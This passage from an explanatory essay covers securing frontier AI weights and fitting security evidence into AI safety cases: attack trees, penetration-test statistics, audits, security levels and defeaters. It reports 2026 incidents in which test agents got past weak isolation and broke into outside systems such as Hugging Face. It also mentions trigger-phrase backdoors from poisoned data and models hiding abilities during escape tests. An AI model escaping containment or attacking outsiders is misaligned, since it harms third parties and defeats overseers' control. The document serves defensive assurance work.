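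The other reason is that weights are easier to defend than most secrets. They fill terabytes, and few employees need to read the whole file. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes out of the company's network would take about eighteen days, which gives somebody a chance to notice. A better training method is much harder to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal one.

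The 2024 report leaves out attackers who tamper with a model, knock it offline or misuse it through its normal interface. For example, it doesn't cover someone who alters the weights to plant a hidden behaviour, because that isn't theft. A developer that used the report's threat model would need other threat models to cover these attackers.

The possible thieves include a hobbyist, a criminal gang, an employee in debt and a foreign intelligence service. Engineers often draw their options as an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the alternative routes to it as branches. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at the weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* explains that these fall into nine categories, beginning with running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. A much smaller tree might have five branches:

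| Branch | What the attacker has to do | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Get into a company computer, reach the storage servers and send the file out | Prompt software updates, separate networks, limits on outgoing data |
| Credentials | Get the login of someone with access and use it | Physical login keys, few people with access, alerts on unusual use |
| Insider | Persuade an employee to copy the file, or become one | Vetting, approval by two people, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them |
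| Supplier | Tamper with hardware or software the developer buys | Inspection of deliveries, few outside components |
| Physical | Enter the datacentre and remove a machine | Guards, encrypted disks |

The tree becomes more useful when the engineers estimate what each route would cost. Suppose the network branch costs an attacker $350,000: $50,000 to get into a first computer, $200,000 to reach the storage servers and $100,000 to send the file out unseen. Bribing an engineer costs $150,000, and every other branch costs more than $350,000. The steps within a branch add up, but the attacker needs only one branch:

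cost of theft = min(network, credentials, insider, supplier, physical)

The developer could double the cost of the network branch without making the weights any safer, since the theft would still cost $150,000. Requiring two engineers to approve every copy would raise that cost to $300,000, assuming the second engineer would take the same bribe as the first.

Safety engineers don't have this problem in the same form. A thief who fails at one door will try the next, but repairing the float switch on the solvent tank doesn't make a seam more likely to leak.

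Like a list of hazards, an attack tree can be incomplete, though RAND's rules for including an attack method were fairly broad. RAND accepted a method if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them vouched for attacks that had never become public.

In AI safety writing, "threat model" often means, more loosely, any route from a model to harm. Examples include a novice using a chatbot to grow a virus and a model sabotaging its developer's research. Neither needs an asset that somebody wants to steal, so a company's safety documents can contain "threat models" even if nobody has considered theft.

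Both meanings apply when the model itself attacks the computers it runs on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 specialists and leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Threat modelling of such "self-attacks" came fifth for cost-effectiveness. In the tree above, the model would be an attacker that starts inside the network, often with valid credentials. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation in July 2026, so leaving that attacker out would be hard to justify.

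### What a penetration test proves

In a penetration test, authorised testers try to break into a system within a limited time and report the weaknesses they find. They attack the computers around the model, whereas a red team testing misuse safeguards tries to get the model to give forbidden answers.

Suppose the developer hires a security firm for three weeks and places a dummy file beside the weights for the testers to steal. The scope the two companies agree in writing includes the office network and the storage servers but not the cloud provider's own machines, which the developer has no right to let anyone attack. The rules forbid bribing staff or interrupting a training run, and name someone to call if the testers break something. To save time, the developer gives the testers an ordinary employee's laptop, assuming a real attacker would eventually get hold of one.

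After a penetration test, the testers report each weakness, how serious it is and how to reproduce the attack. Once the developer has made repairs, the testers repeat the attacks. This retest shows that those attacks no longer work, but it is weaker evidence that the developer removed the cause, because a company can block a stolen password without changing the habit that exposed it.

If the testers copy the dummy file, they have proved that the weights are not secure against people like them. A clean report is much harder to interpret. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has an exploitable flaw, and let d be the probability that the testers would find it. If they never report a flaw that isn't there, then:

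P(flaw given clean report) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If half of a hundred systems have a flaw and testers find it 80% of the time, they find 40 of the 50 flaws and return 60 clean reports, 10 of which are wrong. A system with a clean report therefore has about a 17% chance of having the flaw. If the testers find only 30% of flaws, they return 85 clean reports, 35 of which are wrong, and the chance is about 41%. The likelihood ratio of a clean report in favour of no flaw is 5 to 1 in the first case and about 1.4 to 1 in the second.

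The developer rarely knows d, but can estimate it by planting flaws. If the testers find 6 of 20 planted flaws, 30% is a reasonable estimate of d, at least for similar flaws. The starting probability of a flaw, p, matters as much. For a company that has thousands of computers and updates something every day, 50% is probably too low. If p is 95%, a clean report from the better testers still leaves a 79% chance of a flaw.

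A limited scope can weaken the result further. If there is an even chance that the flaw lies in a part of the system the testers were not allowed to test, their overall detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the probability that a flaw exists despite a clean report is 37.5% instead of 17%. For the tree above, even a perfect test of the network would provide no evidence about bribery.

The result also goes out of date quickly. Suppose that each month's changes to the system have a 5% chance of introducing a new exploitable flaw, and that nobody finds or repairs any. The 17% chance of a flaw after the better test would then rise to about 39% after six months and return to its pre-test level of 50% after about ten.

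Hiring a second penetration testing firm helps if it works differently from the first. Two independent tests, each with an 80% chance of finding a flaw, would have about a 4% chance of both missing it. But two teams with the same tools and training may miss the same flaws.

If both teams find flaws, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose one team finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about four. This is probably an underestimate, because both teams will tend to miss the flaws that are harder to find.

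### Audits and certificates

An auditor checks whether a company has a process and follows it. Companies often show customers an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which means an outside body has examined how they manage information security. Another common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountancy firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, often covering a period of several months.

For example, the AI developer may require staff to close a former employee's account within a day of their departure. The auditor picks 25 former employees at random and finds that staff closed all their accounts on time. This is good evidence that the process exists. But 25 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%, and a thief could get in through just one open account.

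A penetration tester might find that account and use it, which would show how much damage an attacker could do with it. But the tester is there for only three weeks, while the auditor can examine a year of records. A developer could reasonably use the test to show that the system resisted attack in October and the audit to show that staff kept it in much the same condition until March. Neither can replace the other. An audit could confirm that a company always closes old accounts and still miss a storage server that anyone in the office can read.

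Certificates also cover only a stated scope, which customers may not check. A certificate for the department that handles billing is weak evidence about the security of the datacentre where the developer trains its models.

The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues thought both methods needed work. They ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming of AI systems and their infrastructure second in cost-effectiveness. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells both services. They disclose this, and RAND asked its independent reviewers to look for any resulting bias. The recommendation still seems right, because without a common specification, developers could use "penetration test" to mean anything from an afternoon with an automated scanner to two months of determined attack.

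*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) allows developers to leave details of vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them. This is reasonable, since a full report would help attackers, but outsiders often can't check the findings themselves and have to rely on the auditor.

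### Levels of security for different attackers

Calling the weights "secure" is as vague as calling a prescription checker "safe". Security levels make the claim more specific by tying it to the strength of the attacker. RAND's five levels for model weights run roughly as follows:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional criminals looking for an easy target
3. Organised criminal groups and insiders
4. Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organisations
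5. The highest-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations

A system at a given level should probably stop attackers at that level and below. The framework doesn't specify which level a particular model needs. RAND describes its later version for algorithmic insights as conditional, meaning it sets out the protection a company would probably need if it wanted to keep a given secret from a given attacker. The lower-level measures in that version are close to ordinary good practice, which RAND thinks most frontier developers might already follow.

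*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the top level as protection that "could plausibly thwart" attackers with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, divides the work into cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security, which correspond fairly closely to the branches of the tree. Attackers at this level have the resources to attack through any of these branches, so strengthening only one is of little use.

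Testing can support a claim about the lower levels because a good security firm is at least as skilled as most criminals. But no firm can imitate a thousand government specialists working for several years, so at the fifth level the evidence has to come mostly from the design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building for running trained models, divided into strictly separate parts. The design uses data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, and communication rules that engineers have verified mathematically. Such a proof covers every input the rules allow, which no test can do, but it applies to the mathematical description of the system, so someone still has to show that the builders followed that description.

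The levels depend heavily on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security staff and employees of AI companies, and asked how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The published scores are rounded averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Expert judgement is a reasonable starting point when most of the evidence is secret, but a developer shouldn't treat a level as a measurement.

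The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards, come closer to one. During vulnerability analysis, a laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product and tries to exploit them. It then rates how much time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need to do the same, on a scale from basic to high. A product may still pass at the basic level if the attack takes several experts months of work with special equipment, but not if a student could carry it out in an afternoon.

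A laboratory evaluation gives the buyer evidence that a product can resist an attacker of a stated strength. This works well for smart cards because the manufacturer can sell millions of copies of the version that the laboratory attacked. An AI developer's network keeps changing, so an evaluation that took a year would describe a system that no longer existed.

### Security cases

A security case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system withstands stated attackers. For the weights, the claim might be that no criminal group without a state's help can take a usable copy before the end of March. The writer can divide this into one claim for each branch of the attack tree. The warrant for inferring the main claim from these smaller claims is that the tree is complete. The penetration test would support the claim about the network, the audit of closed accounts would support part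 of the claim about credentials, and the claim about insiders would need records of vetting and approvals.

*Arguing Security*, an introduction to the method, recommends that a security case include, or at least build on, an analysis of the threats and of the damage a successful attack would do. The worse the damage, the more evidence the writer should provide. By this standard, the claim that nobody can copy the weights needs far more evidence than the claim that nobody can deface the company's website.

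A security case is useful mainly because it brings scattered evidence together and exposes the gaps. A developer with a clean penetration test, a certificate and a strict vetting policy may not notice that none of them covers the supplier who maintains the storage servers.

*Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviews 51 papers on security cases, selected from 8,440 search results. The most common specific motives for using security cases were compliance with standards and regulation, in eight papers, and the method's success in safety, in six. Borrowing the method from safety is sensible, but it assumes that the method still works when someone is trying to make the claim false.

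Mohamad and colleagues' review found 26 approaches to building a security case, but only four concentrated on evidence. Of the 16 that covered complete cases, five gave no example of what the evidence might be. Test results were the most common kind of evidence in the rest of the literature, so it matters more that a clean test is weak evidence. Thirty-six papers included some validation of their proposals, 21 of them using illustrations made for the purpose. Only five had outsiders do the validation. Mohamad and colleagues concluded that security cases were less mature than safety cases. Their search dates from January 2019 and so misses later work, but their findings give little support to any claim that the method has been shown to work in security.

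Some of the obstacles come from the nature of security rather than the state of the research. A reviewer needs details to judge the argument, but an attacker could use the same details to find weaknesses. A newly discovered kind of attack can also suddenly make the evidence worthless, even if the developer has changed nothing. An attacker who learns that the case covers the network thoroughly but the suppliers thinly will attack through the suppliers, so the average strength of the branches means very little.

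Car makers have had to deal with these obstacles because ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, requires a "cybersecurity case". *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reviews standards, regulations and guidance in the main car markets, including the EU, the US and China, and finds thirteen documents that require or suggest security cases. Mohamad also notes that "acceptably secure" means nothing until the company states the level of security it is aiming for, which can come from regulation or its own policies.

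Mohamad's doctoral work includes CASCADE, a method for building security cases that starts from the assets and fits the standard's requirements. It also builds checks on the quality of the argument into the security case, which Mohamad had found missing from the literature. Security experts at a large car maker helped evaluate the method and found that it suited the company's way of working. This is an encouraging judgement about whether engineers could use the method, but it can't show that the resulting cars are harder to attack.

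His study of how companies handle security evidence may be more useful to AI developers. He found that individual teams mostly produced the evidence, with no company-wide system, and that the problems were more organisational than technical. In a car company, the brake team might assume that the entertainment system cannot send commands to the brakes, while the entertainment team adds a feature that can. Both teams could still pass their own tests. In an AI company, the staff who guard the weights and the staff who give agents access to internal tools could make the same mistake.

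### AI on both sides of the test

AI agents can now do much of a penetration tester's work. A developer can have them attack its systems every month or every night, instead of paying a firm for three weeks a year, so the results should be less out of date. But frequent testing is less informative than it looks, because the tests may all miss the same flaws. If a system has a 50% chance of containing a particular flaw, and twelve independent tests with a 30% chance each of detecting it find nothing, the probability that the flaw is there falls to about 1%. If the same model runs all twelve tests and the later ones only repeat the first one's result, the probability stays at about 41%, where the first test left it.

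Attackers have the same tools. In the attack tree example, the two-person rule raised the cost of the cheapest theft to $300,000. If AI agents cut the cost of the network branch by 70%, from $350,000 to $105,000, that branch would become the cheapest, and the rule would no longer set the minimum cost of theft. AI probably doesn't make an engineer much cheaper to bribe, so a developer may need to move money back to network defences it had thought were good enough.

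The protection needed to reach a security level also changes over time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly powerful. A datacentre built to stop criminal gangs could then face gangs with skills that only states used to have. Any claim to have reached a level therefore needs a date and a statement of which AI tools the attackers have.

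A frontier developer has a head start because it can test its defences with a model that nobody else has. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, so the head start might last about that long against attackers who rely on downloaded models. It is useful only if the developer fixes the weaknesses it finds in that time. It gives little protection against a government with its own models or someone who has a jailbreak for a leading commercial model.

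New software may reduce the advantage. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-generated code can speed up the release of vulnerable software. If faster development raised the monthly chance of a new flaw from 5% to 15%, the clean result that took ten months to lose its value would take a little over three.

AI testers may also attack companies outside the agreed scope. Human testers mostly don't create this risk, because they can lose the contract or go to prison for it. After the break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, a developer that uses AI testers on its own systems would be unwise to rely on a list of permitted targets in their instructions. It should enforce the list with network controls that the agents cannot change, and have people try to get past those controls before the agents start work.

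## How security evidence enters a safety case

A safety case that rests on a model's filters doesn't apply to a stolen copy running without them, even if every test result was correct. Safety engineers met this problem earlier, when they began to build protection systems from ordinary networked computers. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013), whose slogan was "if it's not secure, it's not safe", argued that engineers could no longer assume an "air gap" protected such systems from attack, since the gap often didn't exist.

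In security-informed safety, the writer of a safety case asks how an attacker could undermine each claim. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to change their estimates of how likely each one is to cause an accident. For example, the owner of a solvent tank can estimate from maintenance records how often a float switch sticks. But the chance that someone jams the switch on purpose depends on who wants a fire, which the records may not show.

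The slogan is a little too strong, because stealing a customer list may not injure anyone. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, argues more carefully that a security issue may defeat a safety argument without being a safety issue itself. The writer of a safety case therefore has to find the claims that an attacker could defeat.

### Where a safety argument depends on security

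An AI safety argument depends on security in at least four places:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the safety case | Sub-claim needed | Possible security evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights | The safeguards don't apply to the copy | Stated attackers can't take a usable copy while the case is in force | Penetration tests, audits of access, limits on outgoing data |
| Someone alters the weights or the training data | The test results describe a different model, or one with a hidden fault | The model in use is the one the testers examined, and nobody tampered with its training | Fingerprints of the weights file, records of where data came from and who changed it |
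| Containment fails | The model acts in a setting the case excludes | The model can't reach outside systems, even if it tries | Checks of the isolation before each run, supervised escape attempts, network logs |
| Someone alters logs or test results | The evidence doesn't show what happened | The records are complete and accurate | Logs that neither staff nor models can edit, a second team's repeat of some tests |

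How much the theft of a model matters depends on the kind of safety argument. Theft weakens an inability argument least, because a model that is too weak to help with an attack stays too weak unless the thief trains it further. An argument from safeguards fails completely for the stolen copy. A trustworthiness argument may also fail, because the thief can retrain the model to drop its good behaviour.

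Developers can make theft of model weights harder by redesigning their systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues wanted stronger measures. Their fourth most important measure was hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running, and their eighth was a tamper-resistant module for storing the weights. Both were proposals for future work, so most developers probably can't cite them as evidence yet.

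Bloomfield and colleagues offer a useful precedent for the problem of altered weights, drawn from devices such as infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. Engineers evaluate one pump, so the safety case needs a claim that the supplier delivers equivalent ones. An AI developer can check that the file in the datacentre matches the one the testers used by comparing their fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a whole file. If anyone changes a single weight, the fingerprints will no longer match.

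A matching fingerprint does not reveal tampering that happened before the tests. An attacker who puts poisoned examples in the training data may give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase. The tested and released models would then be identical, and both would have this behaviour. An attacker could also make the system unsafe without changing the model, for example by changing a maximum dose in the hospital pharmacy's drug database, so the developer needs to check every part inside the system boundary.

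Bloomfield and colleagues also consider attacks on the evidence, such as a testing tool made to withhold its findings. Records can also mislead without an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts from exercises with internet access. Staff found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, without finding anything else as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it depends on Claude's judgement of its own behaviour.

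### Adding theft to the risk

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.5% chance a year that its model contributes to a catastrophe. If m is the yearly chance from misuse through the product, t the chance that someone steals the weights and h the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, then the total risk is roughly:

R = m + t × h

The developer's tests and safeguards support a value of 0.2% for m. Its security staff put the chance of theft at 5%, and outside experts think that one theft in ten would end in catastrophe. All these figures are invented. They give:

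0.2% + (5% × 10%) = 0.7%

The safety case fails, although the product itself is well within the limit. Better filters could not rescue it, because theft alone uses up the whole 0.5%. If the developer improves its security until the chance of theft is 2%, the total falls below the limit:

0.2% + (2% × 10%) = 0.4%

The developer could accept at most a 3% chance of theft. The security staff therefore have a target derived from the safety case, which is more useful than an instruction to make the weights "secure".

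They also need evidence that they have met it. Suppose the original 5% chance of theft was the product of a 50% chance that the network had an exploitable flaw and a 10% chance that a thief would use such a flaw within the year. As the penetration-testing example showed, a clean report from testers who find 80% of flaws lowers the chance of a flaw to about 17%. The chance of theft is then 1.7%, and the total risk is about 0.37%. If the testers find only 30% of flaws, the chance of theft is still 4.1% and the total risk is 0.61%. Whether the safety case succeeds after a clean report can therefore depend on the testers' detection rate. This calculation also assumes that thieves get in only through the network, and not, for example, by bribing an engineer.

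The figure for h is probably the weakest, since there is little experience to base it on. With theft at 2%, the case would fail if h were more than 15%.

Time matters as well, because a developer cannot take back stolen weights. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% in each year that a thief holds a copy, the risk grows even when the security stays the same. By the end of the second year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights is about 4%. The risk for that year is about 0.6%, so a case that passed in its first year fails in its second. The danger from an old copy may eventually fall, for instance when anyone can download an equally capable model, but the developer would have to argue for that separately.

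A containment failure would add another term to the sum. Altered weights and false test results are harder to include because they make the 0.2% figure unreliable.

### Two failures of isolation in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testing a model's hacking ability without the public version's safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". In July 2026, two companies found that their tests had not been appropriately contained.

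OpenAI assumed that its agents could not reach the internet and, in most tests, could not communicate with one another. It had some evidence for this, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the isolation. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team began to repair the known faults, and OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July agents had internet access again, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Another team at OpenAI had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how serious the problem was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

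Anthropic assumed that its hacking exercises had no internet connection, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the AI security company that had built them. By 30 July, Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations its models broke into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

A reviewer would have needed different evidence to catch each failure. OpenAI's agents got past a barrier, so the reviewer would have had to ask how hard anyone had tried to break it. At Anthropic the barrier was missing, and checking the connections before the first exercise would probably have revealed this.

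Both companies relied too heavily on isolation. Anthropic admitted it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It believes its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it made this estimate in hindsight.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept many other workloads stopped until it could move them to better-isolated environments. The company designed the new controls so that a single compromised part would not give access to the internet. It also extended monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring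 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and then asked outside partners to check the test environment's isolation before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. During the real test, a monitor should end any run that goes outside the agreed scope.

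With these measures, the developer can support the claim that the model is isolated instead of assuming it, because every check leaves a record that a reviewer can ask to see. The supervised escape attempt is the less reliable of the two checks. If the model fails to get out, that is further evidence of inability, but a model that is hiding an ability might not try its best.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have happened with the intended isolation, but that Claude should behave properly even when other defences fail. A developer could use both isolation and the model's behaviour in a safety case. Suppose isolation is missing in 1% of exercises, and the model attacks outsiders in 30% of the exercises where it can. If the two failures are independent, an attack would happen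 in 0.3% of exercises.

When staff misconfigure a network, it is fair to assume that the barrier's failure is independent of what the model does next, because the mistake has nothing to do with the model. That would have been wrong at OpenAI, where the agents got through the barrier and then into Hugging Face for the same reason, which was that they were determined to finish a task.

### Three ways to arrange the two arguments

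The York researchers Feakins and colleagues noted that safety cases and security cases have remained separate, so the phrase "national security safety case", used in some work on AI, would surprise a safety engineer. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, Johnson and Kelly (2019), also from York, attribute the difficulty of joining the fields partly to mismatched processes and different uses of language.

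Security can be a branch of the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues show how this would work for a device such as an infusion pump. The original case claims that the pump works properly now and will continue to do so, and supports this with narrower claims about its design, configuration, delivery and user training. To add security, the writer states which attackers the case covers, extends the claim about the future to malicious events, and adds claims that confidential information stays confidential and that nobody can use the pump to attack itself or other systems. OpenAI could not have supported a claim like the last one for its agents in July 2026.

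Bloomfield and colleagues found that a significant part of the resulting safety case was about security. Britain's National Protective Security Authority recommends the same general approach. Its *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out the impact of security.

A security branch in the safety case lets the reader trace a hazard to the attacker who might cause it. But the branch covers only attacks that affect safety, and the developer also has to protect customers' records and trade secrets, so the security staff will probably write a second document anyway. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) criticises existing safety-focused techniques for discarding much of the security information.

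Johnson and Kelly prefer to keep the two assurance processes separate and have the teams exchange information at agreed points. One way to record the exchange is to pair each assumption in one case with a guarantee in the other. The literature that Mohamad and colleagues reviewed includes a method by Sljivo and Gallina for building assurance cases from such pairs. For the stolen weights, a pair might read:

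The safety case assumes that the chance that anyone steals the weights this year is at most 2%. The security case guarantees that the chance that a criminal group steals them before the end of March is at most 2%, provided that no model under test attacks the storage servers.

The guarantee doesn't match the assumption, because it leaves out governments and ends in March. This is easy to see when the two statements are side by side. In its exercises, Anthropic assumed there was no internet connection but had no matching guarantee from its partner, Irregular. Asking Irregular to sign one, with the result of a check attached, would probably have exposed the misunderstanding.

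The condition attached to a security guarantee can also make the reasoning circular. The safety team might argue that the model can do no harm because the servers contain it, while the security team argues that the servers are secure because the model won't attack them. Each team could approve its own case even though the two arguments support only each other. Someone therefore has to read both cases, and one of the claims needs independent evidence.

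The developer could instead write one combined case. Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues that concern only security, only safety, or both. A combined case covers all of them, so it is the best place to deal with conflicts. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords slows an attacker, but it could lock out the night pharmacist who needs to overrule the prescription checker. With two separate cases, the security team could count the lock as a success and the safety team might never hear about it.

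The drawback of combining the safety and security arguments is that few reviewers know both fields well, and a change to either argument may mean revising the whole document. According to Johnson and Kelly, who were proposing a rival approach, no unified method had been widely adopted by 2019, mainly because such methods were unrealistic for complex projects.

For a frontier developer, two linked cases, one for safety and one for security, seem the most workable. The safety and security staff are usually different people, their evidence changes at different speeds, and the company can restrict access to the security case without hiding the safety argument. Containment should be an exception, with its own branch in the safety case, because the possible attacker is the model itself and the staff who study its behaviour know most about what it might try. A hospital assessing a single infusion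 pump would find one safety case with a security branch much simpler.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

The developer with the 0.5% ceiling could publish its full calculation. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic and argue that the 10% estimate for the chance of catastrophe after a theft is too low. To check the 2% estimate for the chance of theft, they would need details of the defences that the developer can't safely publish.

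Bloomfield and colleagues suggest issuing a case at different levels of detail for different audiences. The public version could give the main claims, the attackers covered and the conclusions of the tests. This works only if somebody outside the company reads the full version and is free to say what is wrong with it.

METR had limited freedom when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR deserves credit for publishing these terms, but even an unused veto weakens the evidence, because the public never sees a review that a company has blocked.

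A company can also limit a review by date. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the main attack but not the warning signs in May or the response to the outage on 5 July. OpenAI described the excluded events itself, but they matter most for judging whether to trust its claims about isolation.

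Each reviewer who receives the full case becomes another target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it used for public models, and that in May they systematically probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that neither incident exposed anything sensitive, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer could reduce the danger by having reviewers read the most sensitive parts on its own premises, though this would be less convenient for them and might make them less independent.

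### Patches and the tested version

Safety engineers like to test one version of a system thoroughly and then leave it unchanged, whereas security staff want to fix a vulnerability as soon as they hear of it. Netkachova and Bloomfield write in *Security Informed Safety* that cyber issues bring enormous changes to the traditional tempo of engineering. Each patch makes the running system slightly different from the one the testers examined, but delaying it gives an attacker more time.

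The developer can compare the two risks. In the theft example, suppose a newly discovered flaw adds half a percentage point to the chance of theft for each week it stays open. The chance would rise from 2% to the 3% limit in two weeks. If the developer spent four weeks retesting before installing the patch, the chance would reach 4% and the total risk 0.6%, so the case would fail.

Installing the patch at once also carries some risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it disables the misuse filters for a week, and that a week without filters adds 0.1% to the chance of catastrophe. The added risk is then 0.002%, compared with 0.2% for waiting four weeks, so the developer should install the patch first and finish the tests afterwards.

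In the pharmacy, the answer might be the opposite. A faulty update to the drug database could injure patients the same night, while the vulnerability it fixes is dangerous only if someone exploits it. The hospital should test the update before installing it, and perhaps disconnect the database from outside networks in the meantime.

Developers can reduce the conflict by keeping the parts of a system separate, so that a patch to the storage servers does not touch the model or its filters. The safety case can then list in advance the changes that staff may make after a short test. Fingerprints would show that the other files had not changed, although Bloomfield and colleagues warn that showing a digital system is still equivalent after "small" changes can be tricky.

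When the system is a training run or an internal test, the developer can also stop it until both the repair and the retest are complete. In July, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests after the first repair, but in August it stopped many of its workloads until both steps were complete. A pause delays research and can be very expensive, but it harms no customers, whereas switching off an infusion pump could harm the patient connected to it.

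## Doubts and confidence in the argument

A reviewer who distrusts a safety case needs to say which part is wrong. Engineers use the word defeater for a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of defeater.

A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. If the owner of the solvent tank claims that it cannot overflow, a neighbour's photograph of it overflowing rebuts the claim. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the technician filled in all sixty entries of the test log in one afternoon. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim. For example, if the technician only pressed the button on the control panel for each test, his log may be accurate, but it does not show that the float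 works.

The type of doubt determines the repair. Given the photograph, the owner must fix the tank or weaken the claim. If the log is false, somebody has to redo the tests. If the technician used the button, repeating the same test would be useless, and he has to raise the liquid instead. In the last two cases the tank may be sound, but the owner has lost the reason for believing that it is.

### A shutdown test that may not hold under pressure

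Barrett, Fox and colleagues expanded the branch of the cyber template that deals with novel attacks, which Feakins and colleagues had criticised for having no argument. In this version, whose details are all hypothetical, the developer claims that it would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
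- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main claim becoming false.

The warrant is that each step begins as soon as the previous one ends. The time limits of one, five and one add up to seven, so if every step took its full time, an afternoon's delay between steps would make the claim false.

The evidence for the one-day shutdown is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and its warrant is that the test resembled real conditions. The defeater is evidence that decision-makers don't follow the protocol when under pressure to keep the system online. The company loses no revenue in a drill, so the test could go perfectly and still be a poor guide to what decision-makers would do if a shutdown would cost ten million dollars.

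This doubt undercuts the step from the test to the claim. Because the writer has stated the warrant for that step as a separate claim, the doubt also contradicts the warrant, and a reviewer can attach it there.

Until somebody resolves the doubt, the claim about the shutdown counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer might refute the doubt by holding an unannounced drill that really takes the product offline in a busy week. If the doubt is justified, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving an independent authority oversight of the shutdown decision. The case fails if a serious doubt remains after this, but a minor one can stay in the case as a residual doubt, as long as somebody assesses the risk and accepts it.

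OpenAI's pause in training in August 2026 is some evidence that a developer will stop expensive work when it has to. It is weaker evidence that a developer would withdraw a public product, because no customers lost a service they were paying for.

A residual doubt is particularly hard to accept when it concerns novel attacks. Suppose the developer isn't sure that its monitoring would notice one within a day. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate how likely a late detection is and how much harm would follow. But the template relied on monitoring because nobody could assess unforeseen attacks. Barrett and colleagues recognise this circularity and suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the harm from an attack whatever form it takes.

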